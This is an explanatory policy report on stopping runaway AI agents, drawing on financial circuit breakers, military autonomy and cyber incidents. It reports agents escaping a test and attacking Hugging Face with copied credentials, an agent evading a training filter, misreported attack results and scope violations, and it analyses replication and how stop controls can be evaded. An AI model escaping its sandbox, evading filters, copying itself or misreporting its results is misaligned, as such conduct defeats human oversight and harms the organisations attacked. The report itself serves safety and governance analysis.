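Detecting a dangerous action protects people only if someone or something can then stop the agent. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. A kill switch lets a person or a program stop one particular system immediately. Financial markets have relied on both for well over a decade, because trading software buys and sells faster than people can follow.

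### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report from the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

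MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces an edited summary of the report, explains how the fall began. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the software sold faster. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

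By 2:45:28, offers to buy the contract had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund company's software, which had helped cause the fall, kept selling for about five more minutes while prices recovered. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what has happened, so many of the first buyers to return were probably machines. A single episode can't show how far the price would have fallen without the pause.

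Shares in individual companies fared worse. Many trading firms had set their software to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. That was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

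AI agents could create the same problem. If every hospital in a region set its network-defence agent to switch itself off at the same warning sign, an attacker could fake that sign and disable all the agents.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who by mistake installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

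Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and employees generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

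Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off the old program on those servers too.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At a steady rate, these would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Only an automatic stop could have acted that quickly, but a clear rule for staff would also have helped. Had Knight told its staff to disconnect any system they could not explain within five minutes, it would have avoided almost 90% of the faulty trading time. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

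Knight had also treated an earlier incident too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to offer real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send faulty orders. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in July 2026, when they repaired a server that agents had taken over and then resumed the tests.

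### Rules for trading software

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must manage these financial controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

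Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, after mostly listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss and came more than a year after the faulty orders.

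The rules in the United States and the European Union now combine several kinds of limit and stop:

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US and EU) | An order would exceed a preset limit, such as one on credit or price | The firm's software rejects the order |
| Repeat limit (EU) | A trading strategy has run a set number of times | The system switches off until a designated employee switches it on again |
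| Price bands (US) | The price of a share moves too far from its recent level | The market blocks trades outside the band and may pause trading in that share for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Kill function (EU) | The firm decides that there is an emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through |

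The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a trading firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order, so that it can cancel the right ones. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must review and test its emergency arrangements every year.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch the algorithms in real time, with software that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach these people. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets the same five-second deadline for trading venues.

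At its average rate, Knight's faulty program would have made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds an alert can take. Alerts therefore cannot replace limits that reject orders before they reach the market. Some firms also get those limits wrong. *Market Access Rule*, published in 2025 by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms with unreasonable capital limits and others that wrongly exempt some types of order from checks.

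### When circuit breakers go wrong

On 24 August 2015, the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before the US stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Trading in individual securities then paused automatically 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that are traded like company shares.

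The value of such a fund depends on the shares it holds, and many of these had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Safeguards against a crash had contributed to the delay, so one safety measure helped to trigger another. The delay was only part of the explanation, because a large fund holding Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

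The five-minute pauses were too short for some markets to settle, so trading in some securities soon stopped again, according to a participant quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

Meanwhile, the market-wide halt never triggered. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of the SEC's analysis, reports that the S&P 500 fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%. The index still included Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened on their main exchange, so it probably understated the fall. A circuit breaker for AI agents could fail in the same way if it counted their actions from a log that arrived ten minutes late.

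China's stock market circuit breaker lasted less than a week. From the start of 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (Reuters, 2016) reports that the index reached both thresholds on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism from Friday. It denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator also found that the breaker had amplified the market's swings.

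Analysts told Reuters that the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the pause at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would halt trading until the next day, so investors had a reason to sell immediately. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the "magnet effect". In their model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their data support this, but researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in China. An AI agent that could detect it was close to a limit might also rush to finish its task, depending on how its developer had trained it.

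Thresholds for agents also trade false stops against late ones. Suppose each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents normally deletes five files an hour, at random times. A breaker that stops any agent on its 15th deletion within an hour would wrongly stop about seven agents every hour. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce this to about one false stop every four days, but a faulty agent could then delete 20 files instead of 15. Real work tends to come in bursts, so false stops would be more common than calculated here.

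### Why AI agents are harder to stop than trades

During the flash crash, the exchange could pause the futures contract because all trading in it went through that exchange. AI agents act through many websites, networks and company systems, and no single operator controls access to all of them.

Markets also have an obvious measure in price. A falling price does not reveal the cause of a problem, but everyone can see it, and a regulator can base a rule on it. AI agents have no single equivalent. An organisation can count deletions, payments or refused login attempts, but each count detects only some kinds of harm.

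Brokers have to know whose orders they send, but the target of an AI agent may not know who runs the agent. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, as they did in May 2010, but the disclosure of a patient's medical history can't be undone.

An organisation can create similar conditions on a small scale. The hospital could send all its agents' actions through one gateway, a program that checks which agent sent each action, counts it against a limit and blocks it if necessary. The hospital could then stop any of its agents at the gateway. This would not work on an agent that had found another route to the network, or give the hospital control over other people's agents.

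### Stopping a running agent

Suppose the hospital's network-defence agent starts isolating healthy laptops at 3 a.m., and the analyst on duty decides to stop it. She first needs to know which agent is responsible and who owns it, which is easy if the hospital has only one. But if a supplier's agent has started three others under the same login, the log may record only the login and not which of the four agents used it.

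Revoking the agent's credentials is often the quickest next step, because the analyst can do it without finding the machine the agent runs on. It also preserves the agent's records for investigators. But some systems check a password only at the start of a session, so an agent that is already connected may be able to continue. The agent may also have copied other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

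She can then halt the computing. This prevents the agent from planning anything new, but programs it has installed or scheduled on other machines will still run. An abrupt halt can also leave a task, such as moving patient records between databases, half finished.

The stop control should be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with administrator access could disable a control on its own machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform that the chip company NVIDIA announced in September 2026. The platform runs each agent in an isolated sandbox and uses separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave.

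Copies make the task much harder. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent are running. Every hour, staff find and stop 90% of them, and each survivor then starts three more. The number of copies changes each hour by a factor of

(1 − share stopped) × (1 + new copies per survivor) = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

so 400 copies are running after one hour and 160 after two, and it takes about eight hours to get rid of them all. If each survivor starts ten copies, the factor is 1.1. The number then keeps growing, even though staff still stop 90% of the copies every hour.

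Staff would do better to cut off something that every copy needs, such as the account that pays for the computers or access to the underlying model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests from all the copies at once. The developer can't do this when an agent has its own copy of the model. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that AI models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

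Finally, the analyst has to keep running the services that depended on the agent. The agent's blocks on suspicious internet addresses expire after an hour, so real attackers may be able to reach the network again soon after it stops. The hospital needs a simple fallback, such as a program that keeps existing blocks in place until a person reviews them. Staff should practise switching to it, much as European trading firms test their emergency arrangements every year.

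### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier is a name or number that stays with an agent as it moves between systems, like a car's number plate. A registry links the identifier to the person or company responsible for the agent. To be useful in an emergency, the entry would also need to list a contact who can be reached at any hour.

Technical standards already let agents identify themselves to one another and to the tools they use. Blycha and colleagues point out that these standards can show that an agent exists and that a system has authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

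Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The owner would enter each agent in an independent legal registry that ties it to at least one person or company. The agent's rules would be legal documents that software can read, cryptographically linked to the agent. Software would check every action against these rules as the agent acts, taking account of the law then in force. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". Governments could make registration a condition of taking part in the economy.

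Under such a scheme, a medicine supplier's software could look up the hospital's purchasing agent before accepting an order. The record would show that the hospital is responsible for the agent and has authorized it to spend up to $5,000. If the hospital withdrew this authority at 3 a.m., the supplier would reject an order at 3:01, even if the agent were still running and had a valid password.

Blycha and colleagues list some of their proposal's weaknesses: participants outside the framework, dependence on the framework, and difficulties in drafting the rules and in defence use. They leave open who would govern the registry, what legislation it would need and how attackers might defeat it, and they have not tested the architecture in practice.

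Participants outside the framework are the most serious problem in an emergency. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face and would have had little reason to show a registry number. A registry is therefore more useful against a faulty agent with an honest owner than against one that hides its origin.

If the supplier could not reach the registry, its software would have to either refuse every order, including urgent ones, or accept orders from agents whose authority might have ended. A government that set up a registry would need to choose between these in advance, and the right choice may differ between medicines and bank transfers.

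### Who can order a stop

Several organisations may be able to stop an agent, but they control different things:

| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that uses the agent | Its own accounts and machines | Copies elsewhere and other people's agents |
| The model's developer | Agents that use the model on the developer's servers | Copies of the model on other people's machines |
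| The cloud provider | Computers that it rents out, or a customer's whole account | Programs on machines it does not control |
| The European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | An agent that needs to be stopped within hours |

Developers paused training or testing several times in 2026, in addition to stopping the tests in July. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

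On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the run and, within days, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

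These pauses show that developers can interrupt expensive work when they want to, but the companies themselves decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Most of the pauses were also meant to prevent another incident, which is easier than stopping one in progress, as OpenAI found in July.

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's computers without the developer's help. But it may not know that an agent is running on them, or what the agent is doing. Closing the whole account could also shut down a hospital's booking system along with a faulty agent, so a provider will probably hesitate to close one because of a stranger's complaint. A contract could settle in advance whose request the provider must act on, and how quickly.

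The EU's AI Act gave the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would normally gather evidence first, and it may hold a formal dialogue with the provider before it asks for anything. This procedure suits a model that has been unsafe for months better than an agent that someone must stop within hours. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An unreleased model drove most of the July attack, so lawyers could dispute whether the Commission would have any power over a similar test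 today.

Courts can order companies to stop, but they usually act far too slowly for an emergency. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. California alleged that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

In some cases nobody clearly has the power to stop an agent. Suppose one attacks the hospital from rented computers in three countries, under accounts opened with stolen identities. It runs on a model that anyone can download. The hospital can block the traffic but cannot turn off the computers, and the model's developer cannot take back the downloaded copy. Each cloud provider could close the account on its own machines but might not know about the other two accounts. The police would need help from authorities abroad, and the agent could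 move elsewhere before they got it.

Even when one company can stop the agents, it may not know that it needs to, as happened at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face.

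## Defence and cyber operations, where an adversary sets the pace

A hospital can usually tolerate pausing its software agents for an hour, but a warship that pauses its defences while a missile approaches may not survive. Armed forces therefore have unusually strong reasons to let machines act without approval, and they were doing so long before AI agents existed.

### Weapons that fire without asking

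Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile skimming the waves 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 83 seconds; at three times that speed, in 28. If six arrive together, the crew has the same time to deal with all of them.

The ship's last defence is a close-in weapon such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that works over roughly the final 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile crosses that distance in five seconds. In automatic mode, the gun finds and tracks a target, assesses whether it is a threat and, if so, opens fire. If an operator had to approve each burst, the approval would often come too late.

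Crews limit these weapons in ways that don't slow the response to an attack. The gun's short range restricts the area it can affect. The crew can block out directions in which it must not fire, and can leave the automatic mode off until they expect an attack. The software reacts only to objects that move like an incoming threat. These limits amount to an action envelope, and a person on the loop watches and can order the gun to hold fire.

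The arrangement can still fail. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. The crew had good reason to put the gun in automatic mode, but it fired at the wrong object within its range.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can reach targets tens of kilometres away, so friendly aircraft often fly through the airspace it defends. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

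On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

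A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked onto his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews had by then put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire on its own. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were available.

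The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The system was built to face heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If it had mistaken only one mission in 10,000 for an attack, it would have produced about four false targets for the nine real ones. Automated monitors have the same difficulty with rare harmful actions.

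The Tornado's crew died even though people were supervising the system and had the authority to hold fire. The supervisors had a minute to decide, and nearly all their information came from the machine they were supposed to check. A link to another radar, or narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, would have helped more than further training in vigilance.

### The American rules

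The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service explains to mean that people help decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. They can do all of this before anyone switches the weapon on.

The directive also says that a weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems, such as the close-in gun, that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but only if they target objects and not people.

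On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to this policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the description above follows the 2023 text. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In questions published by his office (2026), he asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

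Other official documents already discuss AI acting without prior human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the Pentagon was describing its current practice.

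A limit that exists only as policy is easy to remove. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some American weapons could already act autonomously and that only policy restricts them to semi-autonomous use. In a crisis, a commander could lift that restriction without changing the hardware.

Officials also do not always follow the guidance they have. The Government Accountability Office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts.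 Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But a department that plans to supervise faster weapons would need more staff to teach those principles.

### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it, and it did not include Russia. It covered only the decision itself, so it left both countries free to use AI in the warning systems a president relies on to judge whether an attack is under way.

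Missile-warning systems can be wrong. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

Petrov could use his judgement because he had minutes rather than seconds. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A country whose hidden submarines could retaliate even after a successful attack can wait still longer, since it does not have to fire its other missiles before they are destroyed. The submarines give people more time to decide, which a rule requiring human approval cannot do by itself. A government that wants people to make a decision can look for similar ways to make waiting less dangerous.

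### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. States disagree about whether to add a treaty specific to these weapons.

Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines and blinding lasers, among other things. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years but left open whether it would be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

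According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that vote could not overrule the convention's members.

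Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a ship could keep a gun that shoots down missiles. The UN human rights office adds that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

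The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries had several safeguards removed from a draft of the new text, including requirements that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike and that the weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably".

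Opponents have a better argument when they say that compliance is hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to strike and one that does not may look the same and differ by a line of software. A government might therefore keep its promise and be unable to prove it. A ban on weapons designed to hunt people would be easier to verify than a rule that someone must approve every strike, because there would be test records, manuals and wreckage to examine.

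### AI in cyber operations

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, making several requests a second at its busiest. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

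Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates, and outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

In an evaluation the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the evaluation did not measure how often the model would succeed against an organisation actively defending its network.

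Attacks outside the laboratory have also become more automated. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, which lets the models plan a step, examine the result and try again. The NCSC found that these attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers could not, but that their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

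Cyber defenders have a reason to automate. Suppose an attacker can try to break into 1,000 organisations in a night for little more than the cost of trying one. Each organisation needs to be ready overnight, but few can pay several analysts to wait for an attack that may never come. Software that isolates a suspicious laptop is cheap to run, and staff can reconnect the laptop if the software made a mistake. A defender can therefore automate with less risk than an army can, as long as the software acts only on the defender's own machines.

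### What is known about the attack on the DWP

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November 2026 and took down several online services as a precaution. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The table shows what the government had made public by then.

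| Question | Public answer by 30 November |
|---|---|
| Was the attack deliberate? | Yes. The department called it an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems |
| Who was responsible? | The government had not said |
| Did the attackers use AI? | The prime minister said it appeared so, but the government had not identified the tools or methods |
| Did they take personal data? | The department had no evidence that they did, but it was still investigating |
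| Did they attack other departments? | The prime minister's office said on 27 November that it had no evidence of this |
| Did payments continue? | Yes, as normal |

The main sources on the cyberattack are The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) and IBTimes UK. Neither establishes that an AI agent ran the attack by itself, or that it moved too quickly for the department's staff. An attacker who used a chatbot to write a convincing email would also have been "enabled" by AI. The case is poor evidence for or against human oversight until the investigators publish more.

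If staff can't tell how far an attacker has got, they have to switch off everything the attacker might have reached. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the Department for Work and Pensions for acting quickly but called such shutdowns a "symptom of limited containment". During the department's shutdown, people who needed to claim a benefit or report a change in circumstances had to wait. Dividing the network into smaller sections in advance would let staff, or software, switch off less.

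### The race argument

Many people who want fewer limits on military and cyber AI argue that rivals will automate and the faster side will win, so a country that limits its machines will lose. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a careful version of this case and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

The evidence that rivals will automate is fairly strong, though people often overstate their progress. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. It describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems there, but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest. The lack of end-to-end autonomy suggests that a country that keeps people involved is not yet far behind.

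The United States is also one of the rivals. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo from 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. Russian and Chinese planners can cite this command as proof that their rival is automating, just as the American targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress. Each government's preparations make the other's prediction that its rival will automate more likely to come true, which is an argument for talking to rivals about limits as well as preparing for them to have none.

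Speed matters a great deal when a missile is 28 seconds away, but less in many other operations. CSIS gives two further reasons for autonomy in Ukraine: a strike with a single small drone can require three to six people, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone can overcome jamming without choosing its own target if it continues to one its commander has already approved. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, helps people decide faster by giving commanders a shared picture of the front, but a commander still makes the decision to strike.

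In cyber operations, much of the useful work happens before an attack begins. If attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, an organisation that has already repaired them does not need to react within seconds. Hugging Face took 46 hours to end the July 2026 intrusion largely because nobody connected the warnings, and a faster countermeasure would not have helped until someone did.

Limits on automated systems do not necessarily put a defender at a disadvantage, even if rivals automate and speed is decisive. Requiring a person to approve every shot takes seconds that a ship may not have. But limits set in advance, such as a sector in which the gun may not fire, an authorisation that expires at dawn or a ban on targeting people, add no delay when a missile arrives. The GTG-1002 attackers presumably cared more about speed than safety, and they still made the most important decisions themselves.

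Limits have other drawbacks, however. An enemy who learns that a gun will not fire in one direction may attack from there. A drone that must turn back when it loses its link is useless against an enemy with good jammers. A cap on how many machines a network defender may isolate could stop it before it has contained a real attack. A government can reduce these drawbacks by keeping the details secret or widening the limits in wartime, but it can't eliminate them.

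Weapons without adequate limits also harm the side that uses them. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three allied airmen, and in the days between them the F-16 pilot fired on his own side's radar. Air defences are less useful to an army when its own pilots fear them. Gallego also asked whether enemies might provoke or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allied countries against hosting American forces.

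CSIS recommends that the United States experiment with autonomy in exercises it controls, and evaluate how the systems fail as it gradually gives them more freedom, rather than simply removing people. This is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, because it lets an army learn quickly without making its first mistakes on real people.

### When two automated systems meet

Each country's system has to respond to the other's, and the result may be one that neither government intended. The race argument usually leaves out this interaction because it covers one country's machines at a time.

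Suppose software defending one country's electricity grid detects a probe from a rival, blocks the traffic and disables the server that sent it. The server belongs to the rival's own network-defence system, which treats the loss as an attack and disables two servers in return. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides will have made 300 moves in the ten minutes it takes to wake a minister. She and her counterpart in the rival country will each see their own systems under attack and a log in which their own software appears to have been acting in defence throughout.

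Something similar happened in the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's trades and a five-second pause imposed by the exchange helped break the cycle. Rival armies have no comparable authority that can pause both sides.

Experimental evidence about AI systems in this position is limited. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five language models played the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The models were much weaker than current ones, and a model may behave differently in a game than it would with real forces. The study is a reason to test such systems before connecting them to anything, but it can't be used to estimate the likelihood of war.

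A government can reduce the danger without slowing its defences. It can let software block traffic and isolate machines on its own networks at machine speed, and require a person's approval before the software acts on anyone else's. In the example, the exchange would have ended after the first block. The defender could not disable an attacker's server immediately, but that server may belong to an innocent company the attacker had broken into.

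### Incident channels

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described the channel as still planned at that point. In its announcement, the White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά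 ΤΝ* (2026).

A phone call can stop a government from answering an accident with a deliberate attack an hour later, even though it cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts ten seconds. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July instead of an American company, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion from American computers. An early message explaining that the intrusion came from a runaway test and listing the affected machines could have changed their response. They might not have believed it, but they could have checked the technical details.

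Washington could not have sent that message in time, because OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only a week after it had ended. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

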